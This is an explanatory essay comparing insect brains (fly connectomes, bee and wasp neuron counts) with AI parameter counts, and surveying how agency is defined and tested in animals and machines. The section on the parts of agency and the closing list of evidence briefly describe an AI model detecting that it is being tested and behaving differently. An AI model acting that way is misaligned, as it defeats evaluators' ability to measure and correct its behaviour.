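# Insect brains, parameter counts and agency

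## Insect brains, AI models and the question of size

Insects manage a wide range of behaviour with very little nervous tissue, and biologists study them partly to find out how little a given behaviour needs. The usual example is the worker honeybee, which finds flowers, learns their colour and scent, flies home accurately over several kilometres, and later returns to the same patch. Pfeffer and Wolf (2020), in *Arthropod spatial cognition*, put a worker's brain at about one cubic millimetre and 810,000 neurons.

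GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside an artificial neural network. The nearest equivalent in a bee is the synapse, a contact through which one neuron passes signals to another. Nobody has counted a bee's synapses, but estimates tend to fall around a billion, so GPT-3 has roughly two hundred times as many parameters as a bee has synapses. GPT-3 could write a passable essay, but neither it nor its successors up to 2023 could reliably finish a long task alone. Auto-GPT, a program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop from the spring of 2023, became notorious for repeating steps and straying from its task.

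Bees and GPT-3 would each fail at the other's work. Evolution shaped bees for foraging trips over millions of years, while OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text and gave it no body and no memory beyond the text it was processing. Comparing them is therefore a poor test of which is "smarter". The comparison does cast doubt on the idea that agency (the capacity to pursue goals by choosing actions for their effects) grows with the number of adjustable parts, regardless of what those parts connect to or what shaped them. It doesn't show that size is irrelevant, since AI agents have become far better at long tasks since 2023 and much of that progress came with more computation.

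Besides size, agency may depend on the wiring of the network, the experience or evolution that shaped it, and the body it controls. A separate question is whether size predicts when AI models will acquire dangerous agentic capabilities, meaning the ability to pursue a goal through extended action well enough to cause serious harm, as in autonomous hacking. Someone could hold that wiring explains nearly everything about a bee's agency and still think size is the best single predictor of when language models will acquire these capabilities.

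### Neurons, synapses and parameters

A neuron collects signals from other cells and, roughly speaking, sends out a signal when enough of them arrive together. At most synapses, the sending cell releases a chemical and the receiving cell responds to it. Some synapses make the receiving cell more likely to send a signal, and others make it less likely. The strength of synapses changes with experience, and neuroscientists think much of what an animal learns consists of these changes.

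An artificial neuron is a small piece of arithmetic that loosely imitates this. It takes some input numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with one extra number b, and passes the total through a simple function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weights and b are the parameters. A layer of 50 such neurons that each take the same 100 inputs has 50 × 100 weights and 50 values of b, for a total of 5,050 parameters. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters are counted the same way in a larger network. A network's architecture is the pattern of connections between its neurons. Engineers can arrange 5,050 parameters in many different architectures, and some learn a given task much more easily than others.

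A network's parameters start out random, and training adjusts them. The network makes a prediction, a formula measures how wrong it was (the loss, L), and calculus gives the direction to move each weight to reduce the loss. The training program moves every weight slightly in that direction, w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the step size, and repeats this a huge number of times. A language model is trained to predict the next fragment of a text. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a score, called the reward, instead of a correct answer to copy. Training then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Developers commonly train a language model on text first and then apply reinforcement learning.

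An insect's genes lay down most of its brain's wiring before it has learned anything, so it doesn't start from random weights. Learning then adjusts parts of that wiring. Foraging relies heavily on two brain regions. The central complex tracks the insect's heading, stores the direction it is trying to go and sends steering signals. The mushroom body links smells and sights to reward and punishment.

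### Maps of whole nervous systems

Until recently, most claims about insect wiring were based on studies of a few cells at a time. A connectome instead maps all the neurons in a nervous system, or in part of one, and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers cut or mill a brain into extremely thin layers and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from image to image, and people then correct the software's mistakes, which takes most of the labour.

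Researchers first mapped the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and later the brain of a newly hatched fruit fly larva, which has about 3,000. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the brain of one adult female fly, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) maps a male's brain and ventral nerve cord, the insect's counterpart to a spinal cord. The team ran seven microscopes for 13 months, put about 44 person-years into corrections and counted 166,691 neurons. Their finished paper, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, appeared in *Cell* on 3 September 2026. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, published in *Nature* the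 same year, maps a female's brain and nerve cord. For that map, 155 proofreaders worked over about three and a half years and accounted for 155,916 of roughly 160,000 expected neurons.

These datasets are incomplete. Only 40.1% of detected synaptic connections in the male map, and 18% in the female brain-and-cord map, have a corrected neuron on both sides. Even a complete map would show how many synapses connect two cells, but researchers would still need experiments to measure their effect. They generally use the number of synapses to estimate the strength of a connection, which is reasonable but sometimes wrong.

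The maps are still very informative, because flies resemble one another. When Dorkenwald's collaborators compared the female brain with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain, the numbers of each cell type and the strong connections largely agreed. Berg and colleagues could match 97.5% of the male's neurons to a cell type in earlier maps. The mushroom body is an exception, because its principal neurons vary a good deal from fly to fly and some of their connections are close to random.

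### How many neurons

Biologists can also count neurons without mapping them. In *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, Raji and Potter (2021) stained fly brains with a marker that sticks to neurons, ground them into a suspension of nuclei and counted the nuclei in a known volume under a microscope. Counts from single brains varied widely, so they pooled three brains per sample. They found an average of 199,380 neurons per brain, well above the number in any connectome.

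Honeybee figures are older and less well supported. Pfeffer and Wolf take their 810,000 for workers, and 1,150,000 for the male drones, from earlier anatomical work. Their breakdown by region contains an error, because the 430,000 neurons they assign to the optic lobes, which process vision, and the 720,000 they assign to the central brain add up to more than 810,000. Giurfa (2025), in *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains*, rounds the total to a million. Barrett and Godfrey (2026), in *Sex‐ and Male‐Morph‐Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling*, used the grinding method on a solitary bee, *Centris pallida*, and found 1.44 million brain cells in females and 0.89 million in males, including supporting cells. A million neurons is fine as a rule of thumb for bees, but sex and species can each change the number by half.

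*Megaphragma*, a genus of parasitic wasps about a fifth of a millimetre long, is at the bottom of the scale. Polilov (2012), in *The smallest insects evolve anucleate neurons*, estimated that the pupa's central nervous system has about 7,400 neurons, some 4,600 of them in the brain. Shortly before the adult emerges, more than 95% of these cells lose their nucleus and cell body, leaving only the branches that carry signals. An adult brain keeps between 179 and 253 nuclei, which secondary accounts sometimes misreport as about 200 neurons in the whole wasp. However, the adult total is an inference. Polilov assumed that the neurons survive without their nuclei because a close relative keeps nearly all of its neurons into adulthood. The adults fly, feed and search for the insect eggs in which they lay their own, and they live for about five days at 25 °C, much like many larger relatives. Polilov,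 Hakimi and Makarova (2023), in *Extremely small wasps independently lost the nuclei in the brain neurons*, found the same loss of nuclei in a second wasp family, so it has evolved at least twice.

| Animal and tissue | Neurons | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly, female brain | 139,255 | connectome | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Fruit fly, female brain and nerve cord | 155,916 | connectome | *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* |
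| Fruit fly, male brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | connectome | Berg and colleagues |
| Fruit fly, brain, both sexes | about 199,000 | counting nuclei | Raji and Potter |
| Honeybee worker, brain | about 810,000 | older anatomical counts | Pfeffer and Wolf |
| Honeybee, brain | roughly 1 million | rounded figure | Giurfa |
| *Megaphragma*, brain | about 4,600, nearly all without nuclei in the adult | estimate from pupae | Polilov |

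The fly maps give different neuron counts mainly because they cover different tissue. The nerve cord adds roughly 20,000 neurons. The male total also includes the incoming fibres of sensory cells that sit outside the central nervous system. The female brain-and-cord map omits about 9,390 cells because it lacks the lamina, the outermost layer of the visual system. Counts of the same brain can also differ between data releases. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* used an earlier release of the Dorkenwald data that had 127,978 neurons, and most of the cells still missing from it were light receptors.

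None of that explains Raji and Potter's extra 60,000 neurons, which are mostly in the central brain. They report 101,140 neurons there, against about 39,200 in the female brain-and-cord map. Their optic lobe count of 107,270 is close to the map's count, which is about 91,800, or about 101,000 with the missing lamina cells added back. The map's central brain count is probably nearer the truth, because Berg and colleagues could assign 98.9% of the neuron nuclei they detected to a traced neuron, which leaves too few unassigned nuclei to account for tens of thousands of missed cells. Raji and Potter published before anyone had mapped a whole adult fly brain, so they had no such check. A difference of forty per cent hardly matters in a comparison with models that have billions of parameters.

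There is a more serious dispute over whether an animal's neuron count is a good guide to its ability. Pfeffer and Wolf think the raw count is a poor guide, since a bigger animal needs more neurons simply to serve a larger skin, larger eyes and more muscle. A big brain may also hold few neurons. The sea hare, a giant slug that can weigh more than twelve pounds, has 18,000, far fewer than a fruit fly, according to Stolte (2021), *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains*.

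Some evidence suggests that the number of neurons does matter. As insects shrink over evolutionary time, their brains take up a larger share of the body, and Polilov and colleagues interpret this as selection to keep enough neurons for the animal to function. Barrett and Godfrey note that among primates, neuron number correlates with advanced behaviour better than brain size does. The neuroscientist Wulfila Gronenberg told Stolte that an insect may use one neuron or a handful for a job that takes thousands in a vertebrate, and that the extra neurons give the vertebrate more precision and sophistication. If so, small brains can produce a surprisingly wide range of behaviours, but each more crudely than a larger brain would.

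### Moravec's insect-level machines

Forecasters compared computers with insects long before language models existed. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, compared them by computing speed. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he started with the retina, which engineers understood well enough to imitate in software, and estimated that it did the equivalent of about 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). He scaled this up by weight to get about 100 million MIPS for a human brain, and predicted that cheap machines would reach that speed in the 2020s. His estimate for an insect was around 1 MIPS. He argued that AI programs had been stuck at that speed for decades because research budgets shrank as fast as computers got cheaper.

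Moravec had worked with such machines himself. In 1979 his Stanford Cart, a camera-guided robot controlled by a mainframe of very roughly that class, took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs. A fly would have needed seconds. The 1 MIPS figure was probably too low for an insect. If each of the 54.5 million synapses in the female fly map passed one signal a second, and each signal took one instruction, the fly would need more than 50 MIPS. The Cart may therefore have lacked both an insect's computing speed and the right program.

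## What agency means and how it is tested

Researchers disagree about what counts as an agent. Some biologists apply the word to a bacterium swimming towards sugar, while many philosophers reserve it for creatures that act intentionally. AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people who study human behaviour, according to *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025). Splitting agency into separate abilities removes much of the confusion, because an animal or machine can have some of them without the others.

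### Six parts of agency

Feedback control is the simplest part of agency. A system senses some quantity x, compares it with a reference value r, and acts to shrink the difference r − x. A thermostat does this with temperature. A reflex such as a knee jerk is different because it runs its course without correcting for its result.

An internal goal state is a reference value that a system stores and keeps fixed while its surroundings change. A maggot crawling away from a lamp doesn't need one, because the light guides it continuously. Psychologists have looked for stored goals in rats since the 1940s, using a maze shaped like a plus sign. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, describes a version in which a rat always starts in the north arm and finds food in the west arm. To test whether the rat has learned to go to a place or to turn right, the experimenter then starts it from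 the south arm. A rat that learned the place turns left, and a rat that learned the movement turns right and ends up in the east arm. Rats do either, depending on how long they trained, what they can see from the maze and how aroused they are. Flies also store a goal, at least for direction, in the central complex.

Learning which acts pay means doing more of whatever led to reward. It differs from learning that one event predicts another. Pavlov's dog salivated at the bell, but salivating didn't bring the food. The simplest mathematical account gives each act a single number Q and adjusts it after every try:

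Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward that followed (not the reference value above), and α, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning. Q records only how good the reward was on average, not what it was.

Sensitivity to the current value of the outcome requires more. The animal has to store what each act leads to, store separately what each outcome is worth to it now, and combine the two:

value of an act = Σ P(outcome | act) × V(outcome)

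If a lever has delivered a food pellet on eight presses out of ten, and a pellet is worth 1 to a hungry rat, both formulas give pressing the lever a value of 0.8. If the rat then eats pellets until it wants no more, V falls to 0, so the value of pressing calculated from V also falls to 0 immediately. Q stays at 0.8 until the rat presses again and gets a pellet it doesn't want.

Planning extends this calculation over several acts, so that an act can be worth doing because of what it makes possible later. It is hard to demonstrate because an intermediate step can become rewarding in itself. An ape that has often used a tool to get food may pick up the tool for that reason, without considering its future use. *What can associative learning do for planning?* tested this idea by simulating two well-known planning studies, one with orangutans and bonobos and one with ravens. The simulated learner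 reproduced the main patterns in both without planning. Apes and ravens may still plan, but those experiments can't show that they do. The same problem arises with insects. *Interpreting insect behavior through the lens of executive functions* (2025) argues for applying ideas such as planning and self-control to insects, partly because some ants leave food, fetch a tool and come back, but warns that behaviour this flexible may still come from specialised routines.

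An agent is aware of its own situation if it has information about itself as an actor, such as what it is, what it can do and what others are doing to it, and uses that information to choose. Sensing hunger or knowing the way home isn't enough. AI researchers call this situational awareness, and their usual example is a model that detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result.

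### Two criteria for a goal-directed act

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine gave animal research its standard definition of goal-directed action. The animal must represent the causal link between its act and the outcome, and it must represent the outcome as something it currently wants. These are roughly a belief and a desire. Dickinson's 2016 wording, in *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, also requires the two to combine so that the act is a sensible way of getting the outcome. Psychologists contrast such acts with habits, which a situation triggers because they were rewarded there before.

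Researchers test for the causal link with a procedure called contingency degradation, which *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* sets out. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then delivers the same food whether or not the rat presses. What matters is the difference the press makes:

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

If food used to follow 80% of presses and never came otherwise, ΔP was 0.8. If it now comes just as often without a press, ΔP is 0. Rats that have learned that pressing brings food then press less, even though food still follows 80% of presses.

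Suppressing a brain pathway can disrupt an animal's ability to meet one criterion but not the other. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* reports tests of both criteria in the same rats, with one of two pathways between the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and the prefrontal cortex suppressed. Suppressing the neurons that run from thalamus to cortex disrupted both abilities. Suppressing those that run from cortex to thalamus disrupted only the use of current value.

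### An outcome devaluation experiment, step by step

To find out whether an animal cares about the outcome's current value, experimenters make the outcome worthless and see whether the animal stops working for it. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* describes the usual design for rats:

1. In separate sessions, a rat learns to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar solution.
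2. The experimenter lets it eat or drink as much as it likes of one of these.
3. The rat gets both levers together for the first time, and neither pays out.

Rats typically press more on the lever for the food they still want. Having two levers matters because a full or sleepy rat would press both less. Withholding the rewards matters even more, because otherwise a creature with nothing but Q values would learn during the test that one reward had lost its appeal. With α = 0.1, ten presses for a worthless pellet would lower Q from 0.8 to about 0.28, and the creature would pass without representing the outcome.

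In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained 27 mice to press a single lever for drops of a sweet drink, either chocolate or vanilla. At first every press earned a drop, and later presses earned drops only at unpredictable intervals averaging 30 seconds. One group spent two days on this last schedule and the other spent seven. Before one test, each mouse had 45 minutes of free access to the flavour it had worked for. Before another, it had the same access to the other flavour, to control for general fullness. Each test lasted ten minutes and gave no rewards.

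The lightly trained mice pressed less after filling up on their own flavour, while the heavily trained mice pressed about equally on both days. The team then delivered a drink every 20 seconds but restarted the clock at each press, so pressing delayed the drink. The heavily trained mice pressed more than the others and so collected fewer drinks. When the team suppressed the dorsolateral striatum, a region that neuroscientists associate with habits, heavily trained mice again became sensitive to both changes.

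So the test classifies an act at one stage of training, and five more days of it can change the result. An insect forager that has made thousands of flower visits might therefore fail a test that a novice would pass.

A failure can also mean that the devaluation didn't work. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of experiments on people. In two earlier studies, volunteers pressed keys for snacks, ate one snack until they were full, and then did the test. Most of them kept pressing for that snack, and the experimenters concluded that a single day of training had produced habits. But the volunteers knew they wouldn't have to eat what they earned, so some may have kept pressing because they wanted the snack for later, which would be goal-directed behavior.

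Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money, trained 107 students for one day or three, and then told them that gold would now cost them money. This time 71 clearly cut back on gold. The other 36 changed less, though most of them still cut back somewhat. Longer training didn't produce more habits either. After three days of training, 40 of 52 students clearly adjusted, compared with 31 of 55 after one day. Students who rated gold as less unpleasant changed their behaviour less (a rank correlation of 0.32), and the team found the same relationship when it reanalysed the two snack studies (0.20 and 0.28).

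The criticism is sound, but these correlations are small. Poor devaluation probably accounts for some, but not all, of the apparent habits in the snack studies. The switch from food to money may also have made the students think harder about what they were doing.

An animal that acts on current value can also fail the test unfairly because it hasn't yet learned what the current value is. *Animal emotion* recounts a 1992 experiment in which Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for an unfamiliar food and then made some of them hungry. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others unless they had already tasted the food while hungry. Apparently they had to learn by experience that hunger made the food worth more. A fair test on insects therefore needs an independent check of how much the insect values the food, such as offering bees the devalued food and measuring how much they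 drink.

### Reading agency off behaviour

Researchers use devaluation experiments to try to find out what is going on inside the animal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought this was the wrong place to look for a line between agents and other systems. He argued that a system has beliefs and desires to the extent that it is useful to predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent that has them, which he called the intentional stance. People can also predict a system from its physics, which he called the physical stance. This works better for a falling stone, but the best way to predict a strong chess computer is to assume it wants to win, unless someone has time to trace every instruction.

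Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They consider two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A "device" follows rules that map inputs to outputs, and an "agent" picks actions that serve some goal, with occasional mistakes. Starting from even odds,

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goals under consideration, and D is the same average over all the device rules. Simpler explanations can get more weight in each average.

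Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went round in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured the agent explanation by roughly 900 to one. The method still classed the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, because simple rules would hardly ever have got it there. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer's list of goals and rules, and they call it a subjective probability.

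In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that such a calculation covers only what a system actually does. A rock that happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe would look like an excellent blocker of pipes. The example is slightly unfair, since "stays where it is" is a very short device rule. The paper defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world differently. The rock doesn't meet this definition because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

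In the experiment, a mouse sits in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way one time in four. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. The experimenter then puts the cheese mostly on the left, gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, and checks whether it now goes left. To learn what the mouse wants, the experimenter makes its chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. If changes in the ice no longer affect its choices, being in the right-hand square was only a means to the cheese.

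Kenton and colleagues accept the odd consequence that a thermostat is not an agent, because it won't adapt if the heater it controls starts cooling the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently had they known. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, since the training process adapts but the finished policy generally doesn't. By that reasoning, any insect together with the evolution that shaped it is an agent, so the test is too easy to pass to be of much use. For a bee, the informative question is how much the individual adapts within its lifetime. Fixed parameters don't settle the matter for AI either, because a language model can change what it does when it is told that a tool now works differently.

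The definition of Kenton and colleagues gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a graded score instead. It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with whatever degree of competence fits best, than by guessing at random. For a single choice among n options,

score = average of [ln P(choice | pursuing the goal) − ln(1/n)]

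A mouse that can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. One that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since it is just as predictable. The maximum rises with the number of choices, so scores on long and short tasks aren't directly comparable.

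### A thermostat, a wasp and a chess program

For decades the standard example of fake agency was a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. In 1963 Dean Wooldridge, an aerospace engineer who wrote about the brain, described how the wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, comes out and drags the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects again. Wooldridge reported that she once did this forty times. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for behaviour that seems clever but is mechanical, and Dennett used the story for thirty years.

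*The Sphex story* (2013), by the philosopher Keijzer, traced the anecdote back to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published the forty repetitions in 1879. Fabre also tested a second colony of the same species, whose wasps took the cricket straight in after a few attempts. Around 1900, the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham found that their wasp stopped inspecting after they had moved its prey four to seven times. A popular biology book of 1931 gave both results. Wooldridge listed the book among his references but reported only the forty repetitions.

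Later work was just as mixed. Jane Brockmann's 1985 study is the most systematic that Keijzer found. She moved the prey up to 15 times for each of 31 wasps. Twelve repeated the inspection every time, ten broke the loop, five gave up looking for their prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was adaptive, because prey can get stuck if a wasp simply pulls it in. Some related wasps also turn round by going in. The Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends found that one related species looks after several nests at once, checks each of them, and adjusts how many caterpillars she brings for the rest of that day and sometimes the next. This behaviour is hard to explain if the wasp has no internal goals.

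The table compares the wasp with a thermostat and a conventional chess program, which searches ahead through possible moves using rules and a scoring system that its programmers fixed.

| | Thermostat | Digger wasp | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback control | yes | yes, she retrieves moved prey | loosely, it answers each new position |
| Stored goal | yes, one number that a person sets | yes, at least in Baerends's species | yes, checkmate, set by programmers |
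| Learns which acts pay | no | some wasps, within a few tries | not while playing |
| Sensitive to current value | no | the cricket test can't tell | no |
| Plans several steps | no | the cricket test can't tell | yes |
| Aware of its situation | no | no evidence | no |
| Intentional stance useful | barely | more for nesting than for the loop | very |
| Agent-or-device formula | close to even | depends on which behaviour one counts | strongly agent |
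| Adapts if its effects change | only with its designers | some wasps did | only with its programmers |

The result for the thermostat is nearly even because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near 20 °C" are about equally short descriptions. The wasp's results on adaptation are less clear than they look, because Kenton and colleagues require that a system has had the chance to notice the change, and 15 moves may be too few for a wasp that normally deals with misplaced prey by putting it back.

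The chess program plans further ahead than any mouse, but if someone changed the rules so that the checkmated player wins, it would keep trying to give checkmate until a programmer intervened. A lightly trained mouse adjusts to a comparable change in an afternoon. A system can also appear to want something without planning. Orseau and colleagues point to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose neural network plays at a high level even without the search that normally looks ahead. Describing that network as wanting to win is still far shorter than listing its parameters.

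In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), the psychologist Michael Tomasello places the beginning of goal-directed agency among ancient vertebrates and uses living lizards as a model for them. In his view, simpler creatures mostly respond to stimuli, a lizard compares what it perceives with a goal and can go ahead or hold back, and mammals can also imagine alternative actions before choosing. His minimum for agency is therefore feedback control, a stored goal and self-restraint, which is less demanding than Dickinson and Balleine's two criteria. Insects split from the lineage he follows, the one that led to humans, more than half a billion years ago. Goal-directed agency could therefore have evolved in them independently, even if he is right about vertebrates.

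For an insect or an AI agent, the following observations would be evidence of each part:

- Feedback control: it corrects its course after a disturbance, and goes on correcting until the error is gone.
- Stored goal: it heads for the same end from a new starting point, or after the cue has disappeared.
- Learning which acts pay: it does more of an act that brings reward, and the change depends on the act itself rather than on a signal that came with it.
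- Sensitivity to current value: it stops working for an outcome that has lost its worth, before it has had a chance to relearn, and a separate check confirms the loss.
- Planning: it puts together a sequence of steps that it has never been rewarded for in that order, and no single step was already attractive.
- Awareness of its situation: it changes its behaviour because of information about itself or about who is watching or testing it, when nothing else in the task has changed.

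## Comparing synapses with parameters

GPT-3 has roughly two hundred times as many parameters as a bee has synapses, but that ratio is hard to interpret because one synapse may do more or less computation than one parameter.

### What a parameter count leaves out

A model's parameter count determines how much memory a computer needs to hold it. At two bytes each, GPT-3's parameters fill 350 gigabytes.

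A model's parameter count doesn't include training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹, a billion times more, to train. The parameter count also doesn't measure how much data a model learned from. According to *Hostages* (2026), the largest networks have 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters and train on about 10¹³ words or word fragments, while a person meets perhaps 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood.

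Two models with the same number of parameters can use very different amounts of computation per answer. GPT-3 performs about two operations per parameter for each word fragment, or about 350 billion FLOP. Image classifiers apply the same parameters to every patch of a picture, so they may use each one dozens of times. Since 2024, many language models have written out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which multiplies the computation without adding parameters.

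Many recent models use only some of their parameters at a time. Much of the network consists of blocks called experts, and a small router sends each word fragment to a few of them. The active parameter count is therefore much smaller than the total, and the leading laboratories mostly publish neither. OpenAI gave a figure for GPT-3 but not for GPT-4 or GPT-5. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 essay on forecasting, includes an estimate by the chatbot Claude that GPT-5 may have one to two trillion parameters and use about 100 billion at a time. Claude inferred this from GPT-5's price and speed, so it is little better than a guess.

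### Whether a synapse is worth a parameter

AI researchers sometimes joke about measuring models in bees, with one bee equal to a billion parameters and GPT-3 equal to 175 bees. The billion comes from multiplying about 140,000 neurons in the bee's mushroom body by 7,000 synapses each. But the 7,000 is for human neurons, and the 140,000 covers only one side of the brain. Groh and Rössler (2020), in *Analysis of Synaptic Microcircuits in the Mushroom Bodies of the Honeybee*, give 368,000 Kenyon cells, the mushroom body's principal neurons, for both sides together. The fly brain that Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped has only about 390 synapses per neuron. If bees have the same ratio, a bee's 810,000 neurons have about 320 million synapses in total. A billion is still a reasonable guess, but the true number could easily be a third of that.

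The joke also assumes that a synapse is equivalent to a parameter, which is about right in terms of storage. Measurements of synapse size in the rat hippocampus suggest around 26 distinguishable strengths, or about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26) per synapse. Engineers usually train parameters at 16 bits or more, but they can often compress them to 8 or even 4 bits with little loss of performance.

A connected pair of neurons may be a better counterpart to a parameter than a single synapse. In an artificial network, one weight links one neuron to another, but a fly's neuron often makes several synapses onto the same partner. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned the female brain-and-cord map into a simulated network of 172,433 neurons. That is more than the published count of 155,916, partly because it includes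 6,404 cells that the map labels as non-neuronal. The network has 35.7 million synapses and 11.75 million connected pairs, so counting pairs instead of synapses gives a total about a third as large.

Counting pairs probably gives too low a number, because synapses on different branches of the receiving neuron can have different effects. Neither count includes electrical contacts between cells, which the map doesn't show. The giant fibre, a neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump, makes 13 chemical synapses onto the motor neuron that powers the jump, or 0.5% of that motor neuron's input. In a living fly, the signal also crosses through electrical contacts.

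Real neurons are also more complicated than artificial ones, which add up their inputs and apply a single function. A neuron's branches can process signals locally before the cell combines them. In 2021 the neuroscientist David Beniaguev and his colleagues trained artificial networks to reproduce the output of a detailed computer simulation of one neuron from a rat's cortex, and needed networks five to eight layers deep. If a single neuron does that much useful computation, one synapse may be equivalent to many parameters.

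However, the network needed to imitate a neuron may be much larger than the neuron's useful computation requires. Simulating a computer chip transistor by transistor takes far more arithmetic than the chip itself performs. Carlsmith's shorter piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), lists this among the reasons that brain estimates could be too high. Insect neurons are also built differently from those in a rat's cortex, so the result doesn't apply to them directly.

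Researchers still use such conversions to argue for larger models. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) starts from the human brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, allows for the complexity of neurons, and suggests that human-level intelligence may require 10¹⁵, 10¹⁸ or even 10²¹ parameters. That range is too wide to guide planning. Models with 10¹² parameters or fewer can already recall far more facts than any person, probably because they trained on at least ten thousand times as much text as a person encounters.

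### Counting what a fly can learn

Training adjusted every one of GPT-3's parameters, but a fly that learns a smell changes only a small share of its synapses. The best understood are those from Kenyon cells to the mushroom body's output neurons, which weaken when a smell comes with a reward or punishment. In the network of Minnick and colleagues, 4,504 Kenyon cells make 28,415 synapses onto 104 output neurons:

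28,415 / 35,700,000 ≈ 0.0008, or 0.08%

That is fewer adjustable values than in six small artificial layers, each with 50 neurons, 100 inputs and 5,050 parameters. GPT-3 has about 5,000 times as many parameters as this fly network has synapses, but six million times as many as the fly has synapses of this kind. The comparison therefore changes by a factor of more than a thousand depending on which synapses are counted.

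The 0.08% figure is almost certainly too low, because the tracing of this map is far from complete. But even if the tracers have missed nine out of ten of the Kenyon cells' output synapses, the share is still under 1%.

Other synapses change as well. Groh and Rössler describe experiments in which honeybees that formed a lasting memory of a smell gained input terminals in the part of the mushroom body that handles smell. Young bees lose terminals in the visual part when they first see light. Adding the fly network's 168,315 synapses from smell-processing neurons onto Kenyon cells raises the share to 0.55%. Synapses in the central complex also adjust as a fly learns its surroundings, and nobody knows how many synapses can change in total. Neurons can also become more or less excitable without any change in their synapses.

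Bees devote far more of their brain to this kind of learning than flies do. Kenyon cells make up more than 40% of a honeybee's neurons and no more than 4% of a fly's. A bee has about six times as many neurons as a fly but about ninety times as many Kenyon cells, and many of the bee's Kenyon cells receive visual signals as well as smells. Total neuron count is therefore a poor measure of how the two brains differ, because the bee's extra neurons are concentrated in a region used for learning.

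### The limits of a genome

If learning changes so little of a fly's wiring, the rest must come from its genes and from rules that operate as the brain grows. Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that this is true of animals generally. He attributes most animal behaviour to the genome rather than clever learning, and says animals learn quickly because they are born with highly structured brains. But a brain's wiring diagram is far too complex for the genome to spell out, so the genome must contain a compressed version. Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck.

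The human genome is about 600,000 times too small to list every connection in a human brain. The list would need to give the address of each synapse's target. Picking out one of 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so 10¹⁴ synapses need about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about three billion letters of 2 bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits.

The argument is much weaker for insects. Identifying one of the fly network's 172,433 neurons takes about 17.4 bits, so listing its 11.75 million connections would take about 200 million bits. A fly's genome has at least 140 million letters, or 280 million bits. The list would just about fit, but it would leave little room for instructions for the rest of the fly. Assuming a billion synapses and three synapses per connection, a bee's list would take about 6.5 billion bits, around 14 times the capacity of its genome.

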